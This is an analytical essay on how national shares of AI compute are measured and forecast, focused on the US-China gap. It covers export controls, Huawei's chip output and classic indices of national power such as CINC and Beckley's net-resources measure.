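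A 30% share by 2030 would be hard for China to reach. In the speech that 王 reported, Liu Wenqiang of a government research institute suggested that China's intelligent computing capacity could approach 10,000 exaFLOP/s by 2030, which would be over 90% of all Chinese computing power and 3.9 times the September figure. For that growth to raise China's share from 21% to 30%, the rest of the world's capacity could grow only 2.4-fold over the same period. The world's AI compute grew more than 2.4-fold in 2025 alone.

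Another problem with projecting shares of all computing is that, as AI chips come to make up most of the total, each country's share must move towards its share of AI compute. At current shares, China's would fall from 21% towards about 8%.

### Bessent's shifting baseline

The same drift may explain much of Bessent's forecast. Independent estimates put the American share of AI compute in 2025 at around 75% by host and at least 79% by owner. Bessent's figure for that year, 50%, is far lower and close to Wu's 46%, which suggests that it also includes ordinary servers. If so, the American share of all computing could rise a long way towards 80% without any increase in the American share of AI chips.

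This is a guess, because Bessent has not defined his terms and keeps changing his baseline figure. In April he said that the American share had been "in the 30s" and was now in the 50s, and that he had seen "studies", which he did not name, predicting 70 or 80% in a few years (full remarks in Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In July he put the share at 50 to 60%. Around the start of September, IANS (2026) quoted him as saying "call it, 60% in 2025", but about a week later in Dallas he gave the 2025 figure as 50%.

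The growth the forecast requires depends heavily on the starting share. For the American share of compute to rise from 50% to 80% in three years, its growth factor over that period has to be four times that of the rest of the world. If the share starts at 60%, the growth factor has to be only 2.7 times as large.

Bessent's figure for China is also odd. If his forecast refers to AI compute, shares of 80% for the United States and 15% for China give a ratio of 5.3 to 1. Pilz and Khan projected a ratio of 11 to 1 for the end of 2026, counting compute by the country that hosts it, so Bessent's forecast implies that China will narrow the gap. It also leaves only 5% for all other countries combined.

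| Figure | What it counts | Precision | Counting rule | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu: China 21%, US 46% | Computing power, probably including ordinary servers | None given | None given | None for current shares; a national plan for 2030 |
| Bessent: US 80%, China 15% in 2028 | "Global computing power" | None given | None given | Unnamed studies |
| Chinese ministry: 1,590 exaFLOP/s | Intelligent capacity | 16-bit | Apparently host | The government's own count |

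赵, in *美财长贝森特宣称：美国很快将控制全球80%的算力*, cautioned investors that "compute share" has no authoritative public definition. That applies to Wu's figures just as much.

### "Dark compute" and other mismatched units

In April 2026 a South China Morning Post story suggested that China might have a vast "dark pool" of computing power. The Star republished it as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The story gets this multiple by dividing the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaFLOP/s for March 2026 by the combined speed of China's machines on the Top500 list, about 0.3 exaFLOP/s.

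The factor of 6,000 comes from differences in arithmetic precision and coverage. The Top500 measures 64-bit arithmetic. According to the story, the Chinese total would shrink to between 120 and 230 exaFLOP/s by that standard, which accounts for a factor of 8 to 16. The remaining factor of roughly 400 to 700 comes from comparing a national total with a voluntary list that omits most commercial AI clusters. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, said in 2023 that China had also stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines.

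The United States also has "dark compute" by the same method. Identified American owners hold 79% of world AI compute, or around 15,600 exaFLOP/s at 16 bits, which is more than 8,000 times the Top500 speed of El Capitan, the fastest American machine. The Chinese capacity in the story was not secret, since a vice minister had announced it at a press conference.

A mismatch of units can also make China's compute look tiny. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compares five American AI companies with China's national target of 300 exaFLOP/s for 2025. It credits the companies with 2.21 million H100s at 4,000 trillion operations per second each, or 8,840 exaFLOP/s, and concludes that they have about 30 times China's target. But 4,000 trillion is Nvidia's rating for 8-bit operations when the chip can skip half the numbers because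 they are zeros, while Hanso notes that China's target is for 32-bit operations.

An H100 performs about 67 trillion operations per second at 32 bits, so the same American chips come to 148 exaFLOP/s, which is about half the Chinese target instead of 30 times as much. The target also includes ordinary servers. An official plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for 35% of it to be intelligent capacity. That makes 105 exaFLOP/s, and the five companies have 1.4 times as much. This ratio is no better as a guide to AI, because AI work rarely runs at 32 bits, but it shows that the factor of 30 came mostly from measuring the two sides at different precisions.

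China's own statistics also include figures that are not directly comparable. For the end of 2024, 环球网 gives 280 exaFLOP/s of total capacity, including 90 of intelligent (AI) capacity. People's Daily (2025), in *智能算力规模增长超七成释放啥信号*, cites an estimate from IDC and the server maker Inspur of 725 exaFLOP/s of intelligent capacity for the same year, eight times the 环球网 figure. The lower number seems to belong to the 32-bit series used for the 2025 target. Comparing the later figure of 1,590 exaFLOP/s with that target would misleadingly suggest that China had reached five times its goal.

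Newer chips make national totals even more ambiguous. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场* (杨, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 system, which links 1,024 chips, delivers 1 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 2 at 4 bits. If its speed halves again at 16 bits, the same system could add from 0.5 to 2 exaFLOP/s to a national total, depending on the precision used.

### What governments gain from the numbers

Chinese officials have reasons to report high capacity. Liu called computing power an important mark of national competitiveness, and according to Tao, the central government uses subsidies and other incentives to encourage cities to build ahead of demand. A mayor who has taken the subsidies will want to justify them by reporting high capacity, whether or not anyone is renting the chips.

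CSIS suggests that Beijing's target of 300 exaFLOP/s may be a "calculated feint", modest enough not to provoke the strongest American response. But the target looks modest mainly because CSIS compared it with an 8-bit figure. Beijing has also published much larger numbers every few months since then, which is hard to reconcile with an effort to avoid attention.

The Trump administration treats a high American share of AI compute as evidence that its policies work. Bessent linked the growth in computing power to the president's regulatory, tax and energy policies, and the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) presents infrastructure and deregulation as the groundwork for "American AI dominance". Bessent also needs the lead to look vulnerable, and said in Dallas, "We have to stay ahead because if we get behind, nothing else matters." A forecast of 80% lets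 him make both points, because it implies a large lead that the country has not yet finished securing.

Bessent had to rely on other people's studies because the United States publishes no national count of AI compute. According to The Star, private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards. Zakaria hopes the government has a credible secret estimate. If it doesn't, he argues, it will need new powers to get one, such as the rule the Biden administration proposed in January 2024 to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities. Even a complete census of American data centres would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent from non-American providers in Southeast Asia, so he also wants Nvidia to be required to tell the government who uses those chips.

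## Forecasts of how national shares will change

A country's share of the world's AI compute falls whenever it gets a smaller share of the new chips than it has of the existing ones. The fall can be steep because most of the world's chips are new. If the world's stock grows 3.3-fold in a year, then of every 3.3 units at the end of the year, 2.3 arrived during it, or about 70%. A country's share at the end of the year is

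$$\text{new share} = f + \frac{s - f}{g}$$

where $s$ is its share of the stock at the start, $f$ is its share of the additions and $g$ is the growth factor of the world's stock. A country with 15% of the stock and 5% of the additions drops to about 8% in one year, 5.9% in two and 5.3% in three. It hasn't lost any chips. In the first year its own stock actually grows by 77%.

Slower growth protects old positions. If the world's stock grew only 1.5-fold, the same country would still have 11.7% after a year.

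The formula also applies to a country whose share is rising. Suppose a country with 5% of the stock starts getting 20% of all new chips. Its share of the stock is about 9% after one quarter and about 15% after a year. Shares of new supply therefore give earlier warning than shares of the stock. An analyst could see the change in new supply in the first quarter but might not be sure of it from the stock, because estimates of the compute inside China already range from about 6% to 15% of the world total. However, shares of new supply are more volatile, since one large shipment can distort a quarter, and they miss leases that transfer existing chips from one country's developers to another's.

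### What limits new supply

Chip factories and memory makers determine how much compute the world can add. Electricity, permits, money and export rules affect who gets it and where it goes.

Power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI compute in 2024 and 2025, but chips have been the tightest one in 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). A new chip factory takes two to four years to build. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they had overbuilt after the pandemic, so there are now too few factories. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google chips, went from about 70% utilisation in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of the year. Customers have already booked its next-generation 2-nanometre production through 2028.

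High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the other bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and each gigabyte uses three to four times as much silicon wafer as ordinary memory. The chief executive of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

AI companies used to get around limits on chip production by outbidding phone and computer makers for factory space. That works less well now that AI takes most of the world's working memory and a growing part of TSMC's advanced capacity. CNAS estimates that AI compute production more than triples each year, but that pace will be hard to sustain if the factories are full. If it slows, national shares will also change more slowly.

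CNAS argues that the shortage makes every chip sold to China one fewer for American companies. In March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules stalled sales of the H200 to China, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from H200s to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, which American companies had ordered. The argument is sound, but almost all of the effect of such sales on the compute gap comes from China's gain rather than the American loss. Suppose the United States gets 70 units of new compute and China gets 5, a ratio of 14 to 1. Giving China 5 more units from spare production would reduce the ratio to 7 to 1. Taking those 5 units from American buyers instead would reduce it to 6.5 to 1.

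Money is less scarce than chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put 2026 spending on compute by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion, roughly two-thirds of the almost $1 trillion that companies and governments are putting into data centres worldwide. That share excludes smaller American companies.

### Where companies build

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of the same 100 MW site in ten countries over twelve years to find out what attracts data centres to a country. The model includes construction, chips, electricity, taxes, revenue and the time between approval and first operation. The site is worth about $10 billion in the United States, and the table shows how much several setbacks would reduce that value.

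| Change to the American site | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

In the model, a year's delay costs $550 million, even though a running site earns nearly $200 million a month at first. The loss is this small because the delay mostly postpones the revenue, and the model includes the cost of receiving it later.

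Typical build times are 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These differences matter more for national shares than the 5.5% loss in value suggests. If companies approved identical sites in Texas and Germany on the same day, the German site would open 18 months after the Texan one. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the world's stock of compute would by then be six times as large as when the Texan site opened. The German site would have newer chips, which perform perhaps 1.7 times as many operations per watt, but its initial share of world compute would still be little more than a quarter of the share the Texan site started with.

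The United States ranks second in the model, after the UAE, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. A long war in the Gulf would drop the UAE to sixth. The ranking compares countries by the return on a single site and doesn't predict how many sites each can power or staff. It also leaves out China, so it is useful for estimating how the chips that China can't buy will be divided among other host countries, but much less useful for estimating the compute gap between the United States and China.

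### Huawei's roadmap

China's share of new supply depends heavily on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are far more powerful, so Huawei's output would amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million.

If Nvidia's share of new chips is the same as its share of existing compute, a little over 60%, the world will add about 38 million H100e in 2026. Huawei would supply roughly 2.3% of that. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and to keep that share they would need about 1.9 million H100e of new chips. Huawei would supply less than half of those, so the rest would have to come from smaller Chinese designers, legal imports or smuggling.

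Some of Huawei's 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that the company may not be able to replace. In Epoch AI's breakdown, 750,000 use a slower type of memory, 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. The analysts expect the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Nvidia is also getting more compute out of each gigabyte. According to the forecast, Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total compute of around 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 with only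 Chinese HBM, or about 11% if it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply.

By then, the main constraint would be shifting from memory to the chips themselves. US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuitry, which it calls LogicFolding, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

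Other forecasts reach similar ratios. The Institute for Progress (IFP) expects Chinese production to be 1–2% of American production in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still projected that its compute would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

The CFR analysis assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, and called this assumption very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now estimates the same number for that year. Forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei could make and could do so again. The ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's has changed much less, because Nvidia's output grew too.

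### The rule of November 2026

Export controls can change the flow of chips faster than building a factory can. They can also cut off rented compute that a country is already using.

In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its review of applications to sell certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits exports of a chip to half the amount that its maker ships to customers in the United States. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calculated in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that H200 exports at the full cap would raise China's total processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level. Just 280,000 of the chips would match Colossus 2 as it stood in March. Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had arrived by November. A forecast based on what the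 rules allow can be far too high if the buyers' own government discourages imports or the seller has better customers.

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which means it applies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work, and that the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around limits on physical shipments.

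The rule still regulates shipments of chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of Total Processing Performance. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s:

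$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758$$

That threshold is low compared with the deals that have become public. Tencent's contract for 15,000 B200s in Japan would be about fifty times above it. Splitting a contract among several sites won't necessarily keep it below the threshold, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. Sites that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

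The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to make smuggling harder. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia, which would raise Malaysia's share of compute by location and the American share by ownership. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories.

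Suppliers and banks reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If they succeed, China's user share will fall.

Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

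Before the rule, ServerNews reported a forecast that Chinese companies' rented foreign compute would grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That growth would only have roughly kept pace with the world stock, which triples every year. Whether it happens now depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it enforces the rule.

### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published two weeks after the rule took effect, estimates how the gap would change under two American policies. Under the looser policy, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud companies. Under the stricter policy, the US government enforces its restrictions on chip rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium Group also varies how successfully China expands its own chip production.

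| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, successful Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These ratios compare compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese companies. They apply the host rule to one country and the user rule to the other, so they aren't directly comparable with other current estimates, such as Parrack's 9 to 1. A chip in Texas that a Chinese company rents counts toward both totals. Suppose the United States hosts 70 units and Chinese companies use 15, of which 5 are in American data centres. Rhodium's method gives 4.7 to 1, but American companies can use at most 65 of those 70 units, so the ratio by user would be 4.3 to 1. The difference would be largest in the looser scenario, in which Chinese customers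 rent from American cloud companies.

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027 from 6 to 1 to 12 to 1. Chinese companies would keep the chips they already own, but rented chips make up 36% of the compute available to them in ChinaTalk's count. Ending every rental would immediately raise a gap of 6 to 1 to about 9.4 to 1, and losing smuggled chips and H200s could plausibly account for the rest.

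By 2030, China's own production matters as much as American policy does. If enforcement is strict and the Chinese expansion is weak, the gap is 3.4 times as large as it would be with either looser controls alone or a successful expansion alone.

The successful expansion looks hard to achieve under strict controls. If the United States had 12 units of compute to China's 1 in 2027 and doubled its total every year, it would have 96 units in 2030. China would need 19.2 units to narrow the gap to 5 to 1. It would therefore have to add 18.2 units while the United States added 84, or 22% as much. That percentage would be nearly the same if American compute tripled every year. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output in 2028 will be about 1% of Nvidia's with Chinese HBM, and 11% with an enormous smuggling operation.

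Even in the weak expansion, China would have to add 5.5% as much compute as the United States. Huawei isn't China's only chip designer, and two more years of growth in memory production could help a good deal, but Rhodium still seems optimistic about Chinese chips in both of its cases for 2030. If so, the gap under strict enforcement could exceed 17 to 1.

Rhodium Group thinks a mixture of the two policies is most likely, because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House to keep the government from committing to either.

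### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The main objection to strict export controls is that they strengthen the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue, experience and programmers who learn its software. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that three years of controls have promoted self-reliance in this way. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* also finds that restrictions have accelerated Chinese investment, and adds that Beijing has retaliated with its own licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals. Jensen Huang of Nvidia makes the commercial case that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American compute.

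On Rhodium's figures, Chinese self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030 but couldn't make them counterproductive. Even if strict controls guaranteed that China's expansion succeeds and looser controls guaranteed that it stays weak, the American lead in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either policy. Under any milder assumption, strict controls leave a larger American lead. Critics would need to show that the harm comes after 2030, or that China's expansion could go further than Rhodium assumes.

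The same 5 to 1 gap would give the United States more leverage over China under looser controls than under strict ones. With looser controls, much of China's compute would consist of American chips or rented American capacity, which Washington could refuse to renew. With strict controls, China would have its own chips and factories, and Washington would have much less to withhold. This is the best argument for Huang's position, but it matters only if a future US government is willing to cut China off.

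Defenders of controls reply that Huawei is short of memory and advanced machines, not customers, and that more demand won't supply those quickly. CFR points out that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing is already trying to do without American chips and is likely to continue whatever Washington does. If that is right, looser controls would give China more foreign compute without doing much to slow its domestic programme. CSIS treats controls as half of a strategy, with faster building in the United States as the other half, so success depends on the gap between the two countries and not on stopping Chinese production.

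The reply seems stronger for the next few years than for the 2030s. Memory shortages can last two or three years however high demand is, but a protected market could matter a great deal over ten years.

The two sides also tend to cite different measures, self-reliance and share of world compute. Self-reliance is the fraction of China's chips that Chinese companies make, and it can rise while China's share of world compute falls. Stopping all imports would bring self-reliance in new chips to 100% even if Huawei made no more chips than before. Evidence that Chinese companies are buying more Ascends therefore doesn't show that controls are failing to widen the compute gap. The Cipher Brief's claim that Chinese developers are learning to make progress with less hardware is a more serious challenge, because needing less hardware would make the compute gap less important even if the controls worked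 as intended.

The most prominent companies on each side have money at stake. Nvidia earns revenue from every chip it sells to China. The chip shortage reduces its immediate loss from export controls, since other buyers will take most of what it can make, but it has a long-term interest in keeping Chinese programmers on its software. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants the government to maintain the controls and argues that the first nation to build powerful AI will gain "a decisive strategic advantage". It competes with Chinese developers and rents nearly all of its chips, which exports to China would make more expensive. It also wants to slow frontier AI development, and Rhodium Group explains that the United States could accept a slowdown only if China slowed down too.

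Neither company's interest makes its argument wrong. The production forecasts from Epoch AI and CFR can be checked against Huawei's shipments, but the predictions about dependence and strategic advantage are much harder to test. They also depend partly on whether self-improving AI would make a temporary lead permanent.

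## What earlier indices of national power measured

Political scientists ranked countries by their shares of material resources long before anyone measured shares of AI compute. Some of their indices cover two centuries, so researchers can check how often the side with more resources won conflicts. It won only somewhat more often than chance, and indices that use different resources disagree about which country is ahead today.

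### Six resources, averaged

The most widely used index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the dataset behind it, covers 1816 to 2022 and six resources. Two are military (spending and number of troops), two are industrial (energy use and output of iron and steel) and two are counts of people (everyone, and those who live in cities). A state's score is its average share of the world total:

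$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{\text{amount of resource } k \text{ in state } i}{\text{amount of resource } k \text{ in all states}}$$

A score of 1 would mean that one state had all the world's soldiers, steel and people. The United States had the highest score on record in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the manual for a software package researchers use to handle the data.

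The shares below are invented, but they are lopsided in roughly the way that American and Chinese shares are.

| Resource | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Military expenditure | 36% | 12% |
| Military personnel | 6% | 12% |
| Energy consumption | 16% | 24% |
| Iron and steel | 4% | 54% |
| Urban population | 6% | 24% |
| Total population | 4% | 18% |
| **CINC (average)** | **12%** | **24%** |

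Country B scores twice as high as Country A, and steel supplies 9 of B's 24 percentage points. Without steel, A would score 13.6% and B 18%, or about 1.3 times as high. The index doesn't count A's universities, software companies or chip designers.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) has China passing the United States in 1995 and then pulling far ahead. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021) reject this result in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, since few people would say that China has dominated world politics since the 1990s. Lind (2024) lists other odd results. CINC has the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviets were falling behind in technology, and it ranks India as the world's third-largest power in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and Britain. The usual explanation is that CINC measures a country's size but not its sophistication.

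Steel production was a sensible measure of national power in 1910, when a country that made a lot of steel could build railways, artillery and battleships. It still makes up a sixth of the score in the Composite Index of National Capability, although it is now a much weaker indicator of which countries have the best weapons. Compute could also become a weaker indicator of power if future AI systems needed far fewer chips.

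CINC is also sensitive to errors in its data. An early version of the dataset listed Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15.2 million instead of 1.004 million. Correcting the error cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. Estimates of compute have a similar weakness, as Epoch AI's correction for one type of Amazon chip showed.

A share of compute has one advantage over CINC. If researchers add a missing country to a compute dataset, the American and Chinese shares fall in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Under CINC, the ratio between two countries' scores can change. Suppose researchers add states that double the world's total and urban populations but have none of the other resources. Country B's score depends more on population than Country A's, so B's lead over A falls from 2:1 to 1.8:1, even though neither country's resources have changed.

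Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, thinks critics and users of CINC often expect the wrong thing from it. Scholars use it to explain broad patterns in how major powers have behaved over time. Kitchen calls treating it as a measure of a state's general ability to impose its will "a category mistake", because power depends on who is trying to do what to whom.

### Counting warships

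George Modelski and William Thompson's 1988 work on sea power is the closest precedent for ranking countries by a single technology. They measured each major naval power's share of the group's combined naval strength from 1494 onwards. A state needed at least half of the total to qualify as the leading "world power". Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States each reached that threshold.

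A new unit can be worth several old ones, which is the problem H100-equivalents are meant to solve. Modelski and Thompson faced the same problem with warships and repeatedly changed the kind they counted, from armed sailing ships to larger ships with more guns, then to battleships, and after 1945 to aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines.

Even so, a lead in ships could lose its value quickly, and a lead in AI chips is even less durable. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship's speed and heavy guns made every older battleship look obsolete, including those in Britain's own large fleet. Germany could then compete in the new type without first matching all the old ships.

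By the naval standard, the United States is already the leading power in compute. It hosts around 75% of the world's AI compute, and a 9 to 1 gap with China gives it 90% of the two countries' combined total. Because the American share is already above 50%, a threshold at that level would give no further warning if the lead kept growing.

The comparison with navies also has limits. A government can order its warships to blockade a port, but most AI chips belong to companies that use them to answer customers' questions or rent them out. Naval supremacy didn't amount to hegemony either, since Napoleon controlled much of Europe while Britain had the stronger navy. Fisunoglu and colleagues call measures based on sea power useful but leave them out of their own comparison because the data don't cover the whole period consistently.

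### Parity and concentration

Power transition theory, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, uses the ratio of two countries' power instead of each country's share of world power. According to the theory, a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state. Researchers commonly consider the two states to be at parity when the challenger has between 80% and 120% of the dominant state's power.

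Whether China is in that range depends on the measure. One measure multiplies gross domestic product (GDP) by a score for political capacity, which reflects life expectancy and how much tax a government collects compared with what it could collect. Another multiplies GDP by GDP per head. The table uses results from Fisunoglu and colleagues and from Lind, and the last row converts a 9-to-1 compute gap.

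| Measure | China compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| CINC | Ahead since 1995 |
| GDP, adjusted for local prices | Ahead since about 2015; 130% in 2023 |
| GDP weighted by political capacity | Close to parity around 2019 |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per head | 36% in 2023 |
| AI compute | About 11% |

China has already passed through the danger zone on adjusted GDP. It is less than halfway to the zone's lower edge on the measure that uses GDP per head, and far below that edge on compute.

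Scholars also disagree about whether parity between rivals is stabilizing. Balance-of-power theorists expect roughly equal rivals to deter each other, so they would see a widening compute gap as dangerous. A power transition theorist could find the same gap reassuring, at least until the weaker country started to catch up.

To describe the whole system with one number, James Lee Ray and J. David Singer proposed a concentration index in 1973. For $n$ states with shares $s_1$ to $s_n$, it is

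$$\text{CON} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^2 - \frac{1}{n}}{1 - \frac{1}{n}}}$$

Squaring the shares gives large states more influence on the result. The terms with $1/n$ scale the index to 0 when all states have equal shares and 1 when one state has everything.

The index is a poor indicator of hegemony, because very different distributions of power can have almost the same score. If one state holds 60% and four others hold 10% each, the largest outweighs all the others combined. The squared shares add up to 0.40, and the index is 0.50. If two equal rivals hold 44% each and three other states hold 4% each, the squared shares add up to 0.392, and the index is 0.49. Anyone who used the index for AI compute would also have to look at the individual shares.

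### Beckley's test of net resources

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in his 2018 article *The Power of Nations* that CINC and GDP fail because they are gross measures. They count what a country produces without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people. A poor country of a billion people can have a huge economy but very little left over.

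Beckley would ideally have drawn up a full balance sheet for each country, but the data don't exist for enough countries and years. As a rough substitute he used

$$\text{GDP} \times \text{GDP per head} = \frac{\text{GDP}^2}{\text{population}}$$

If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country gets a quarter of the other's score. The size of the economy also counts, so a small, rich country like Luxembourg does not rank as a superpower.

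Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, describes three tests that Beckley ran, the first on a set of historical rivalries. GDP and CINC make nineteenth-century China look like a superpower, stronger than Britain, although Britain beat it in both Opium Wars. Beckley's measure gives Britain three times China's power in 1870. It also gives a better picture of the Cold War, when gross measures showed the Soviet Union gaining ground while its net position declined.

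The second test measured how often the side with the higher score prevailed in a large sample of wars and lesser disputes. In the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, which records cases where one state threatened or used force against another, the side that scored higher on Beckley's measure prevailed 70% of the time, compared with 64% for both GDP and CINC. In the third test, Beckley reran earlier studies with his measure in place of theirs to see whether it fitted the results better.

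A coin toss would pick the winner half the time, so gross resources do modestly better than chance at 64%, and 70% is a modest further improvement. Reardon finds the case studies much more persuasive than the statistics and asks why the gross measures do so well if they are as flawed as Beckley claims. He thinks the likely reason is that the two kinds of measure differ mainly for large, fairly poor countries, and that disputes involving Russia and China account for much of the gain. The correction may make little difference for most other countries.

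Beckley extended the argument in a book, *Unrivaled*, which predicts that the United States will remain the only superpower for decades. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, Emma Ashford of the Cato Institute objects that multiplying GDP by GDP per head doesn't measure the security costs, human capital and investment flows that Beckley says are important. Joshua Shifrinson of Boston University's criticism seems more damaging. He objects that Beckley never says how much power a state needs to count as a great power. Soviet GDP was never more than 40% of American GDP, yet the Soviet Union competed with the United States for over forty years.

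### How far behind a great power can be

To find the missing threshold, Lind took a list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 that most historians accept and compared each one, decade by decade, with the leading state of its time. The median great power had 27% of the leader's GDP, and the middle half of cases ranged from 17% to 45%. For GDP multiplied by GDP per head, the median was 15% of the leader's figure, and the middle half ranged from 8% to 28%.

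Beckley interprets China's score of 36% on his own measure as putting it far behind the United States. Lind therefore reads the same score differently, as more than twice the relative strength of a typical great power. She concludes that the world already has two superpowers, and that overtaking the United States is the wrong standard for judging China.

Lind also found that GDP per head alone was useless for telling great powers from other countries. Because it is an average, it doesn't show what a country can achieve in the fields it prioritizes. The Soviet Union's GDP per head never rose above 37% of the American figure, but the country still built world-class rockets and nuclear weapons by concentrating money on them.

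Her thresholds are less firm than they look. She defined each range as the middle half of the great-power cases, so a quarter of the cases fall below its lower end. The historians who listed the great powers had surely noticed which states had large armies and economies, so it isn't surprising that those measures reproduce the list fairly well.

Lind's thresholds don't give a clear answer for AI compute. China has about 11% of the American total, which is below her range for GDP but inside her range for Beckley's measure. The result depends on whether compute is more like GDP or Beckley's measure, and there is too little history to tell.

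Lind also finds that some countries have the resources of a great power but choose not to use them. In 1980 Japan scored 32% on GDP multiplied by GDP per head, well above the median, but its military spending was 6% of the American level. A country could likewise host an enormous number of AI chips but have little military or diplomatic influence.

### Gross and net compute

A count of chips is a gross measure in Beckley's sense. It leaves out how efficiently a country uses its chips and how many it could spare for something new. Correcting for one of these can raise a country's estimated power while correcting for the other lowers it.

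Suppose one country has 80 units of compute and needs 60 to serve its existing customers, while another has 10 and needs 4. The ratio of gross compute is 8 to 1, but the ratio of spare compute is 20 to 6, or 3.3 to 1. If the first country gets 40% of peak speed from its chips and the second gets 25%, the ratio of useful spare compute is 8 to 1.5, or 5.3 to 1.

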